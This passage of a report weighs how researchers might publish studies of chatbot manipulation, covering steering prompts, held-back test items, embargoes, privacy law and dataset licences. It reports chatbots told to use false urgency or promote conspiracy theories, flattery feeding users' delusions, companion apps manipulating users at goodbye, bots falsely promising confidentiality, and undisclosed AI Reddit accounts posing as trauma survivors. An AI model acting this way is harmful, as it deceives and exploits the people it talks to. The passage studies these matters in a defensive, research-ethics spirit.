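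In half of these conversations, the steering prompt told the model to use manipulative cues, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. In the other half, it gave the model only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The researchers then tested whether people would act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and participants finished with a debriefing that included a video and a compulsory quiz.

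The model's effects were largest in the investment task and smallest in the health task, where one version strengthened people's views less than the cards did. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to do so, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. But the explicit instructions made no significant difference to what people believed or did in nine of the study's twelve comparisons between the two versions.

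Imitators can learn from the study's main result that detailed instructions to manipulate are often wasted effort, and defenders can learn that a filter which searches system prompts for such instructions will miss many prompts that work just as well. Withholding the steering prompts would not have kept this result from imitators, because nobody would sensibly publish the study without it.

The paper's appendices contain the one-sided arguments, the petitions, the survey questions, definitions of eight manipulative cues and the descriptions used to create simulated users, but not the wording of the steering prompts. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2026) said it was releasing "all materials necessary to run human participant studies using the same methodology". Taken literally, that includes the steering prompts, because nobody could repeat the main comparison without them. Akbulut and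 colleagues say only that they aim to release their data.

### Conspiracy theories on request

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) published their steering prompts word for word in a supplement to *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers measured belief on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation.

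| Experiment | Model and instructions | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away | Belief rose 13.6 points | Belief fell 12.1 points |
| 2 | Ordinary GPT-4o | Rose 11.9 | Fell 12.9 |
| 3 | Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | Rose 4.6 | Fell 11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 | Rose 16 to 23 | Fell 17 to 25 |
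| 4 | GPT-5.2 | Fell 14.0 | Fell |

When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against it instead. The other three models in the fourth experiment complied in 88% to 97% of theirs. All four developers have since released newer models, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

Participants whom the chatbot had misled then talked to a second chatbot that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this left their average belief almost 6 points lower than at the start. The researchers measured belief straight after the correction, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

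Costello and colleagues published their prompts and put the conversations online for anyone to browse. They didn't release the version of GPT-4o without safeguards, but their second experiment suggests that withholding it protected very little at the time, because the ordinary version attempted to promote the theory just as often, in 97% of conversations. Publishing the steering prompts probably added little danger too. Going by the paper's description, they are plain instructions, and a propagandist could write similar ones without help.

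The conversations may be more sensitive than the prompts. If an archive links each conversation to the change in the participant's belief, someone could use it to train a more persuasive model. Costello and colleagues handle the example in their paper well by marking the invented evidence as false and showing the chatbot's later correction beside it, so that anyone who copies the picture also copies the correction.

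### One harmless example at five levels of detail

A hypothetical cookery app called Ladle has a chatbot that helps people choose between two dinners. The chatbot sometimes steers them towards soup by claiming that nearly everyone else picks it, though the app has no data on what anyone picks. Researchers find this false claim in 24 of 200 test conversations (12%) and could publish any of the following.

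| Level of detail | What a verifier gains | What an imitator gains | What is already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and rate: false claims about popularity in 12% of conversations | A figure to compare with a new test | Almost nothing | Chatbots sometimes make things up |
| Category definition: the chatbot says that most people choose an option, with no data to support it | A way to label new conversations consistently | A name for the tactic | Marketing textbooks describe it as "social proof" |
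| Paraphrased example: the chatbot told an undecided user that hardly anyone eats pasta in cold weather | A chance to judge whether the label is fair | A line to adapt | Shops and advertisements use similar lines |
| Full prompt set: all 200 test questions, with the settings | The means to repeat the test exactly | Little for a product team that wants a tactic, but enough for a provider to train its model to pass | Ordinary questions about dinner, though not this selection |
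| Ranked tactics or training data: which of five appeals sold the most soup, or thousands of labelled replies | The means to check the ranking and test defences | The best tactic, or material for building it into a model | Often only what companies know from private tests |

The first level is easy to publish but hard to check. With 24 cases in 200 conversations, the true rate is probably between 7% and 17%. Suppose another team writes its own questions and finds a rate of 3%. Without the original questions, the second team can't tell whether Ladle has fixed its chatbot or the first team's questions encouraged the false claim.

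Researchers should nearly always include a definition and a paraphrased example, which help readers a great deal with hardly any benefit to imitators. They should usually publish their test prompts too, especially if they name a product, because a company accused of manipulating people should be able to see what the researchers asked. If the full set stays private, the researchers should still give the company the questions behind its own score.

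A product team gains the most from the last level, the ranking of tactics. The earlier levels describe what one chatbot does, but a ranking shows what works on people, and a company could apply it to other products, such as loans or companion apps. Researchers with such a ranking could publish the range of effects and the general lesson, and give the full breakdown to regulators and other researchers on request. For example, the farewell study could have reported that its most effective tactic caused no more backlash than a neutral goodbye, without naming the tactic.

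This would have had a drawback, because users can't guard against a tactic that nobody describes to them. Describing all the tactics with paraphrased examples, but without their individual scores, would give users much of what they need. Some readers would guess which tactic worked best, but a guess is less useful to a product manager than a measured effect.

Where a steering prompt belongs in the table depends on how hard it was to find. If a plain instruction is enough, as it was for most of the models that Costello and colleagues tested, outsiders learn little from seeing it published. If the researchers spent weeks finding words that get past a model's refusals, they have a jailbreak, and an embargo makes sense.

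### What open methods let readers check

When Costello and colleagues changed a steering prompt to require only accurate arguments, the chatbot lost about two thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories. This simple defence was incomplete because the model could still mislead people by selecting true facts. Other teams can test the same defence on newer models only if they know what both versions of the prompt said.

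The techniques can also do good. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes conversations in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, police charged a gunman found on Trump's property with another attempt. The odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second attempt were about half as high among people who had taken part in the debunking conversations as in the comparison groups. The paper lists the chatbot's persuasion strategies with examples. One strategy was to point out that unfounded theories can disrespect victims. Few people would want that list kept secret, although it also shows ways to change people's minds.

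Openness also exposes mistakes. De Freitas and colleagues write that, in the backlash experiment, two of the tactics did not differ from the neutral farewell on any risk to the company. But people who saw one of those tactics rated the company's liability at 66 out of 100 on average, against 58 for the neutral farewell, a statistically significant difference. They also write that curiosity helped to explain all three measures of engagement in the experiment on conversation length. For the number of words, however, the 95% interval after a long conversation runs from about −2.4 to 1.9, which includes zero, and the result after a short one is no clearer.

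Neither error changes the main findings, but a company that relied on the discussion alone would underestimate its legal risk. Readers can correct both errors because the full statistics are in the paper.

The conspiracy study has a similar discrepancy. According to the abstract, participants rated the misleading chatbot as more informative and collaborative than the truthful one. But a later analysis, which pools all four experiments and includes only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, reports higher overall ratings for the truthful chatbot. Both could be right if the newer models in the fourth experiment reversed the earlier pattern, or one could be an error. Anyone with the data could quickly find out. This matters because a misleading chatbot that people also prefer would be much harder to keep off the market.

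The Google study depends on a judge model to count manipulative cues, and Akbulut and colleagues report its accuracy. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set chosen to include difficult ones. Agreement between the judge and outside experts on a small sample from that set was 0.15, little better than chance. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for such errors to explain. The exact percentages are less reliable, and readers know this only because the appendix includes the judge's poor results as well as its good ones.

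Secrecy would also help providers dismiss their critics. A provider can say that a hidden test was unfair, and the researchers can't show otherwise without revealing it. If providers were the only ones who could study manipulation in detail, the public would have to rely on them to report their own failures.

### Vetted access

Under vetted access, researchers apply for the sensitive material, explain what they want it for and agree not to pass it on. This suits ranked results and steering prompts that took skill to write. Conversations with real people may also need controlled access, mainly to protect the participants' privacy.

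It is hard to decide whom to trust with the material. A companion-app company may employ researchers with excellent qualifications, while a student, a journalist or a scientist at a little-known university may find it hard to prove good intentions. Authors also change jobs and stop answering email, and they may be slow to help someone who wants to prove them wrong. It is better to leave the decision to an archive or university office with written criteria and a deadline for replying. It should also record who received the material, which would help to trace a leak.

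### Held-back test items

A team can publish part of its test and keep the rest private. This gives imitators less material and, more importantly, catches providers who train their models to pass it.

Suppose a team with 660 prompts publishes 440 and keeps 220. A year later, it tests a new model that shows the behaviour on 5% of the published prompts and 30% of the private ones. The margin of error for the difference, at 95% confidence, is:

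1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 440 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 220) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points

A gap of 25 points is far too large to be chance. The provider has probably trained on the public test questions, perhaps without meaning to, since published questions can end up in the text that companies collect for training.

If many of the prompts are variations on the same few examples, as in DarkBench, a random split would leave near-copies in both the public and private sets. A model trained on the public prompts would then do well on the private ones too, and the gap between the two scores would disappear. Holding back whole groups of related prompts avoids this, although one set may be harder than the other. The team can measure that difference by running both sets on models released before the test.

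Private prompts don't stay private for ever, because researchers who test a model on a company's servers send the company their prompts, and it may keep a copy. Researchers should therefore replace the private prompts from time to time and publish the old ones. Until then, outsiders can't see whether the prompts are fair, but an independent reviewer could inspect them. Before testing, the researchers could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of prompts that would be different if anyone changed the file. Once the prompts are published, the hash would prove that nobody had swapped them after seeing the results.

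### Delayed release

Waiting is useful if something is likely to change in the meantime. If a provider is fixing a jailbreak, the researchers can publish the finding now and the steering prompt after the fix. They should announce the release date at the start. Otherwise, everyone may move on to other work and the prompt may never be published.

Delaying publication helps much less with a ranking of tactics, because people will be about as easy to influence next year. It might make sense to wait for a regulator to finish an investigation or for a new law to take effect, but otherwise the choice is between publishing the ranking and restricting access to it.

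Long delays also make results harder to check, because companies replace their models quickly. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data for their fourth experiment. If they had held back their prompts for a year, other researchers might no longer have had access to the model by the time the prompts were published.

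## When may researchers quote a real person's conversation with a chatbot?

Researchers can decide for themselves whether to publish a prompt they wrote, but a conversation usually involves someone else, who may have told the chatbot things that no friend or doctor knows. Researchers' obligations to that person depend largely on where they got the excerpt.

| Source of the excerpt | Who could suffer from publication | What researchers need before quoting | Sensible default |
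|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own test account | Almost nobody, unless the tester used real details | A label that marks the user as fictional | Quote as much as the point requires |
| A participant who consented | The participant and anyone the participant mentions | Agreement to publication as well as analysis | Short quotations that the participant has approved |
| Text that someone posted or leaked online | The writer, who may not expect strangers to study it | A legal basis in Europe, and usually an ethics review | Paraphrase, or ask the writer |
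| Court records | Users, including children and people who have died, and their families | The filed document, and a note of who alleges what | Quote the chatbot and leave out private details |

Test accounts give researchers the most freedom to quote conversations. For a report by the American campaign group ParentsTogether Action (2025), adults spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI chatbots through accounts registered to children. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a similar test from October 2026, in which CCDH, the nonprofit that X Corp. sued, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about eating disorders, drugs and self-harm from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. No child took part in either test, so the groups could publish answers that nobody should publish from a real child's chat.

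When a tester has posed as a child, the caption still has to identify the user as fictional, since readers will otherwise picture a real child. Testers should also invent the details, because a tester who describes her own divorce to sound convincing puts information about her real former husband into the transcript.

### When does a conversation count as personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a living person whom somebody could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A chat log saved under the user's name is personal data. If researchers replace the name with a code and keep a list matching codes to names, the log is pseudonymised but remains personal data for them. Until recently, lawyers disagreed about whether it was also personal data for someone who received the log without the list.

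The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question on 4 September 2025 in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, marked with codes that Deloitte could not trace to the writers. The SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. Several writers complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, which found a breach.

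The Court decided three points, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the organisation that receives it. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB could not justify failing to inform them by arguing that Deloitte could not identify anyone. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical words.

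Lawyers call this the "relative" approach, and *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, concludes that the Court has explicitly confirmed it. For chatbot research, it helps most when one organisation passes data to another. Suppose a charity collects logs from users, strips out the names and sends them to a university that has no realistic way to find out who wrote the logs. The university may not be handling personal data, but the charity still is, and it should have told the users at the start that the university would receive their logs.

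The ruling helps much less with publication. A paper's readers include the user's colleagues, relatives and former partners, some of whom will recognise the user from details that would not identify them to the research team. An excerpt that is anonymous while the university holds it can therefore become personal data when a journal publishes it. The Court did not rule on that situation, but this conclusion follows from a test based on what each recipient could reasonably find out.

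In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. It would write a version of the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, define scientific research and make it easier to reuse data for research. In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, urged lawmakers to drop the new definition of personal data because it went further than the Court had. The law won't change until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text and it takes effect, so researchers should plan around the current wording.

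### Health, sex and politics

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions, among other things. It does so because people can lose a job, a family or, in some countries, their freedom when such information is exposed. It forbids using this information unless a listed exception applies. The Court of Justice reads the categories broadly, to include facts from which a reader could infer something sensitive.

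Conversations with companion apps contain a lot of this material. Even the fact that someone has a romantic relationship with a chatbot arguably concerns their sex life, and a user who explains why she can't sleep may be describing her health. Researchers should assume that the stricter rules apply to any log longer than a few messages.

Three exceptions matter most for research. A person can give explicit consent. National or EU law can permit the use for scientific research, with safeguards. The third exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and researchers often overestimate its scope. A woman who writes about her depression under her own name on an open blog has probably met that test. The position is much less clear for the thousands of ChatGPT conversations that appeared in Google's search results in the summer of 2025. Their users had created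 a link to share a chat and ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but some apparently didn't realise what the box did. OpenAI soon removed the option. Text that a hacker or a careless company exposed does not meet the test, because the users didn't publish it.

### The research and academic-expression rules

Under the GDPR, researchers may normally reuse data collected for another purpose, and they needn't contact every person in an existing data set if that would take disproportionate effort. In return, they must collect no more than they need, and work with data that doesn't identify people whenever that is enough for the purpose.

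That last condition limits quotation. Researchers who count guilt trips in 5,000 conversations need access to the text, but they can report the count without quoting any of it. If a paraphrase would make the same point, it is hard to argue that the research needed the user's own words.

A separate provision protects academic expression, alongside journalism, art and literature. It requires each EU country to make exemptions where they are necessary to reconcile privacy with free speech, and these exemptions vary widely. In the UK, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, the exemption can apply if the researcher intends to publish and reasonably believes that publication is in the public interest. This could protect a scholar who quotes a politician's leaked chats with a chatbot, but it would be a weak defence for printing a lonely stranger's messages to make the paper more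 vivid. A team with members in several countries should check which country's exemption it is relying on.

### Consent to analysis and consent to publication

Consent under the GDPR must be specific, so someone who lets five psychologists read her chatbot logs has not agreed to have them quoted in a journal, where her employer could read them. She can also withdraw her consent and tell the psychologists to delete their copy, but nobody can take back a quotation that a newspaper has already repeated.

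The confusion is common because "consent" can mean either a legal basis for using personal data or an agreement to take part in research. European universities often rely on their public task, not consent, as the legal basis, but still ask participants to agree because research ethics requires it. A form written for either purpose may say only that the team will use the data "for research", which a participant could reasonably take to mean tables and averages.

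A better consent form lists analysis, short quotations, longer excerpts and depositing the log in an archive as separate choices. It also gives the last date on which participants can withdraw in time to keep a quotation from being published. The best protection is to show participants the exact words before publication. Chen and Hiniker came close by letting interviewees choose which screenshots to hand over. Consent may be less free than it looks if a participant is in a crisis or hopes the study will get a company punished, so it is worth asking again a few weeks later. For a minor, researchers need a parent's permission and the child's own agreement.

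### Ethics review in the United States

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules, binds federally funded research, and many universities apply it more widely. An institutional review board (IRB), a university's ethics committee, checks studies that involve human subjects. A living person counts as a human subject if researchers gather information by interacting with them or use private information that could readily identify them.

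These rules cover an experiment in which volunteers chat with a manipulative bot, but normally not an audit that uses only test accounts, because a chatbot isn't a human subject. Studies of existing data can be exempt from most requirements. Those that use publicly available information are exempt even if the information identifies people. Those that use private records are exempt if the researchers note the information in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, don't contact the people concerned and don't try to work out who they are.

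American researchers can therefore study public Reddit posts about companion apps without asking the writers. But an exemption only settles whether the study needs consent and full review, not whether it would be decent to quote a particular post. Someone who describes an abusive marriage to a small, sympathetic forum has made it public, but doesn't expect to find it in a business-school paper. The European rules would require researchers to justify quoting that post, while the American ones mostly leave the ethical decision to them.

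Review boards protect the people in a study. Under the Common Rule, they should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings, so a board's approval is no evidence that publishing a ranked list of manipulative tactics is safe for future users.

### The transcripts that the goodbye study withheld

De Freitas and colleagues shared their data and code but withheld the transcripts because of IRB restrictions. Their paper draws on very different kinds of conversation, and the case for withholding them is stronger for some kinds than for others.

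Before the audit, the team searched 25,658 existing conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl" to find out whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Most of the conversations came from users of Flourish, and the rest came from Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and an earlier experiment on loneliness. The paper reports only counts, such as 2,399 farewells in 20,810 Flourish conversations. These were enough to answer the question without publishing anyone's private chat.

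Volunteers in the later experiments typed whatever they liked for up to fifteen minutes. An ethics board has good reason to restrict those transcripts if the volunteers never agreed to publication. In the audit of six apps, however, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chat and the researchers supplied the goodbye. Restricting those 1,200 conversations too would protect nobody and would stop outsiders from checking whether the coders judged the apps' replies fairly.

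An ethics board generally holds researchers to what they told their participants. A team that wants to publish transcripts has to say so in its first application and on its consent form. It should also describe its machine-written test chats separately so that they don't fall under a rule meant for people.

### Logs donated by people whom chatbots harmed

The most important excerpts are often the hardest to handle. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. All 19 people's logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was sentient or that the user had discovered new physics.

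Some of the logs came through a survey that asked for volunteers for research on how chatbots interact with users and might unintentionally cause harm. Every question was optional, and only four people gave their age or gender. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people with such experiences, which removed identifiers with each person's consent before the researchers saw the logs. The researchers also used software to look for names, email addresses and phone numbers and replace them with invented ones. An ethics board approved the study.

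Moore and colleagues decided not to release the full logs, but they did print a summary of what happened to each of the 19 people and dozens of short quotations, some of which express love or suicidal thoughts. They do not report, in either their description of the data collection or their ethics statement, whether participants had agreed to be quoted word for word or saw the quotations beforehand. The consent form may well have covered this, but a sentence about it in the paper would have informed readers and given other teams a model to copy.

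The quotations from chatbots are easy to defend. In one, the chatbot tells a user that an idea is "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". A reader learns more about flattery from that line than from a percentage, and it reveals almost nothing about the user. The summaries of individual participants are harder to justify. Several participants had already appeared in prominent news stories, so a reader could use a summary to identify one of them. The paper also counts how many logs contained each theme, and those counts would have supported most of the same conclusions.

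One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and the paper summarises and quotes that log. Neither the GDPR nor the Common Rule covers people who have died, so the most painful excerpts have the least legal protection. Families can agree to share a log, and may badly want the public to see it. Researchers should still ask what the person would have wanted, and show the family the exact text.

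Quoting only the chatbot is a good rule, but it doesn't always protect the user's privacy. Moore and colleagues found that 36.3% of the chatbots' messages restated what the user had just written. A reply that begins by summarising someone's breakdown is as revealing as the message it answers. Researchers need to read the chatbot's lines as carefully as the user's and cut any part that repeats the user's story.

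The study also used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label the messages. Reading 391,562 messages by hand would have been impractical, but participants may not expect their logs to go to another AI company, even with the names replaced. A European team would have to tell them about this when collecting the logs, for the same reason that the SRB should have mentioned Deloitte. Gemini also had to copy out the exact words that supported each label, so anyone who shares the output of such a tool has to delete those quotations first, or they will accidentally publish thousands of excerpts.

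Sharing labels without the quotations can still be very useful. The paper gives two figures, a third and 17%, for how often chatbots encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts. The second may be a mistake, because 16.7% is also the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Someone with the labels could check which figure is right without reading the messages.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) was stricter with its 185 reports of harm. It withheld everything people had written in their own words, though researchers can request the coded data under a formal agreement. This is safer for the people involved, some of whom appear only in other people's accounts. But readers have to trust the coding, and a company that disputes it has no examples to respond to. When a paper claims that a chatbot behaved in a specific way, a few approved quotations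 are worth the extra work.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Some people don't know they are talking to a chatbot. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

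None of the users had consented, and the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers nevertheless told the model that the users had given informed consent. A university ethics committee had looked at the plans in 2024 and called this study exceptionally challenging. It advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

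The researchers told the moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first refused to stop the paper, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. In late April 2025 the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment. Reddit's chief legal officer called it morally and legally wrong and announced formal legal demands. The university then said the researchers had decided not to publish.

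By then a short draft was circulating, which reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. The withdrawal left that figure in public without the full methods needed to check it, and people still cite it. Even so, publishing in the normal way would have rewarded the team for ignoring its own committee, and other teams would have learned that they risked nothing worse than a warning.

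Under American rules, just reading the forum would probably have been exempt. Posting replies to change users' minds is an interaction, which would have made those users human subjects. A review board can waive consent, but only if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. A study in which an AI invented a rape to win an argument with a stranger would have had trouble meeting those conditions. The board can also require researchers to explain the study to participants afterwards.

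Other researchers can quote the AI's comments, because no real survivor or counsellor wrote them. But people wrote the replies, sometimes about their own lives, because they believed they were answering another person. Researchers who want to use those replies should paraphrase them or ask the writers for permission.

### Chats that end up in court

A researcher's test chat can become evidence in a legal case. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the notice quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The testers worked for the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America.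 The exchange probably comes from *No License Required*, a report on therapist chatbots that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) published with PIRG earlier that year.

Brinsa reports a second example from a filing in the case. A character called Kai, who said he was 21, assured a tester who claimed to be 12 that "no one can see us". This account comes from a commentator's blog and is less well supported than the therapist chat, for which Jones links to the page of the notice. Anyone who quotes either exchange should take the words from the filing and say that the user was a tester.

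Both chats are safe to print because no real patient or child took part. In the same bankruptcy, the company planned to auction the real chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts on 1 December, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The histories include talk of self-harm and eating disorders, and each is linked to a profile and an IP address. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the opening bidder offered $10 million through a company formed a day before the bid, and that the deal would put no privacy limits on the buyer. Attorneys general from 42 jurisdictions objected.

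A buyer might one day offer such logs to researchers. A court's approval of the sale would not mean that the users had consented, and the Illinois Attorney General notes that Character.AI had told consumers it would not sell their personal information. Researchers should treat the logs as private and quote them only with the user's consent.

Being part of a court case doesn't make a document public either. In The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, the court ordered the company to give the other side 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. A confidentiality order lets lawyers and their experts examine them but gives nobody else a right to see or quote them. Researchers should quote only what a court has placed on its public docket, and check shortly before publication whether a judge has since sealed it.

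Open filings also need care, because a complaint gives one side's account and usually quotes the worst messages. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over chatbots that posed as doctors. According to the law firm Dechert, the state alleges that a user-created character named Emilie claimed to have attended medical school and practised psychiatry for seven years. Researchers must keep the words "the state alleges" until a court has made a finding. They also need to check the filing date, which Dechert gives as 1 May and New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) gives as the following Tuesday. Including the case number in the paper lets readers look up the suit.

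Conversations from families' lawsuits are the most sensitive. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and the case ended in a settlement in October 2026. Garcia chose to make the case public, and researchers may fairly discuss her allegations about the chatbot. They don't need to reprint Sewell's most intimate messages when quoting the chatbot's replies is enough. A European researcher who copies an American filing must still follow the GDPR for every living person it names.

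### People who never agreed to anything

Users tell chatbots about their husbands, mothers, bosses and children. These people haven't consented to the research, the user's consent doesn't cover them, and most will never learn that a conversation about them exists. The GDPR gives them their own rights over information that identifies them, and a user's account of her brother's addiction is health data about the brother. If telling him would take disproportionate effort, the research rules may excuse the team from doing so, but the team must still protect his interests in some other way.

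Long before chatbots, American regulators had to consider the privacy of people whom research participants describe. In the late 1990s Virginia Commonwealth University sent adult twins a questionnaire with questions about their relatives' health. One twin's father read it and saw that his daughter was asked whether he had suffered from depression. He complained, and federal officials faulted the university's review board for failing to consider whether the relatives were human subjects too. Under the Common Rule, relatives can be human subjects if researchers receive private information about them and could readily identify them from it.

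Researchers usually can't ask everyone mentioned in a log for permission, and asking could be dangerous. A letter to a violent husband would tell him what his wife has been saying to a chatbot. Researchers who study manipulation seldom need details about him. If a companion app answers a woman's goodbye by telling her that her husband doesn't understand her as it does, the finding is that the app used her marriage to keep her talking. The team can remove his job, his illness and the affair she suspects. If the excerpt makes no sense without those details, the team can describe the tactic in its own words, or reproduce it on a test account with an invented husband and quote that conversation instead.

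## What do dataset licences and platform terms allow researchers to publish?

Researchers without their own chat logs can search public collections, some of which hold a million or more real conversations. Two of the largest, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are free to download, but their owners set different terms for what researchers may share.

A copyright or database licence gives permission to copy protected material, such as a story a user wrote or the way somebody selected and arranged a collection. The EU also gives database makers a separate right to stop others from taking a substantial part of the contents. A contract, often made by clicking a button before a download, can forbid things that copyright law allows, but it binds only those who accepted it. Privacy law protects the people in the conversations, who are not party to the agreement between the dataset's owner and the researcher.

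Permission from one source doesn't remove other restrictions on publishing. A researcher may have a licence to copy a chat about someone's depression and still break the GDPR by publishing it. A user's consent to be quoted also doesn't release the researcher from an agreement with the dataset's owner.

### How WildChat collected its conversations

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, built the WildChat dataset by offering people free chatbots in exchange for permission to collect their chats. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Ai2 hosted them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Users needed no account and gave no personal details, according to Ai2's project page. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that the chatbot site asked users for consent twice. The second pop-up read: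 "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

The first large release held a million conversations from April 2023 to April 2024. A later release has about 4.8 million and runs to July 2025, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time.

The pop-up mentioned publication, so users gave clearer consent than researchers get from most public data. Gupta and colleagues still wonder how many users read it or understood what might follow. Someone who clicked OK to get free access to GPT-4 may not have expected a stranger to quote her in a paper about manipulation.

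### From ImpACT to ODC-BY

Ai2 first released WildChat under the low-risk version of its ImpACT licence, whose terms depend on how risky Ai2 considers a dataset or model. According to Ai2's overview, people may share low-risk material with others but must keep medium- and high-risk datasets inside their own organisation.

Even under Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), anyone who shares the data must bind recipients to a list of forbidden uses, such as military surveillance. Before releasing a modified dataset, they must also tell Ai2 what it is for. The list forbids spreading machine-written text without making clear that a machine wrote it, so a quoted chatbot reply needs a label. "Distribution" includes publication and public display, which may cover a long excerpt in a paper.

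On 26 June 2024 Ai2 moved WildChat to a much looser licence, ODC-BY, and extended the change to copies that people had already downloaded. The update note on the dataset's page doesn't explain why, but Ai2 probably had the same reason as for Dolma, a huge collection of training text it had moved to ODC-BY ten weeks earlier. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explained that researchers were using Dolma in unexpected ways and needed "a more flexible license".

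Related datasets can have different terms. *WildBench* (2024), a benchmark that uses conversations held back from WildChat, came out under the ImpACT licence in the same month that WildChat's licence changed from ImpACT to a different one. Researchers therefore need to check the licence of the exact file they downloaded.

The Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-BY) lets anyone copy, share and adapt a database, even commercially, as long as they give credit. It combines a copyright licence, a licence of the database right and a contract. For WildChat, the contract may matter most, because American law has no separate database right, the EU grants its own mainly to European makers, and a large set of unselected chats probably has little copyright protection as a collection.

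ODC-BY covers rights in the database, but not copyright, privacy or data protection rights in the individual conversations. If a user pasted in a colleague's email, the licence doesn't give anyone permission to reprint it. Ai2 also gives no warranty that the contents are free of other people's claims. The licence doesn't forbid attempts to identify users, nor does it require people to delete downloaded conversations that Ai2 later removes.

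### The LMSYS-Chat-1M agreement, clause by clause

The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), came from a team based at several American universities. The team ran a free website with 25 models from April to August 2023, where visitors could chat with one model or compare the answers of two. The million conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use, which is weaker evidence that they expected publication than clicking OK on a sentence that mentioned it.

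The team tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them. An automated filter flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total.

Anyone who wants the data must first accept a licence agreement on Hugging Face. The agreement allows research and commercial use, but its conditions are much stricter than ODC-BY's.

| Subject | What the agreement requires | Where the wording leaves doubt |
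|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | No attempt to identify anyone or infer sensitive personal data | Labelling users as lonely or depressed may count as inferring health data, even if the researcher names nobody |
| Passing data to others | No distributing, copying, disclosing, hosting or otherwise transferring the dataset to a third party | The clause doesn't mention extracts |
| Unsafe content | Suitable filters before training a chatbot on the data | It sets no rule for quoting offensive text |
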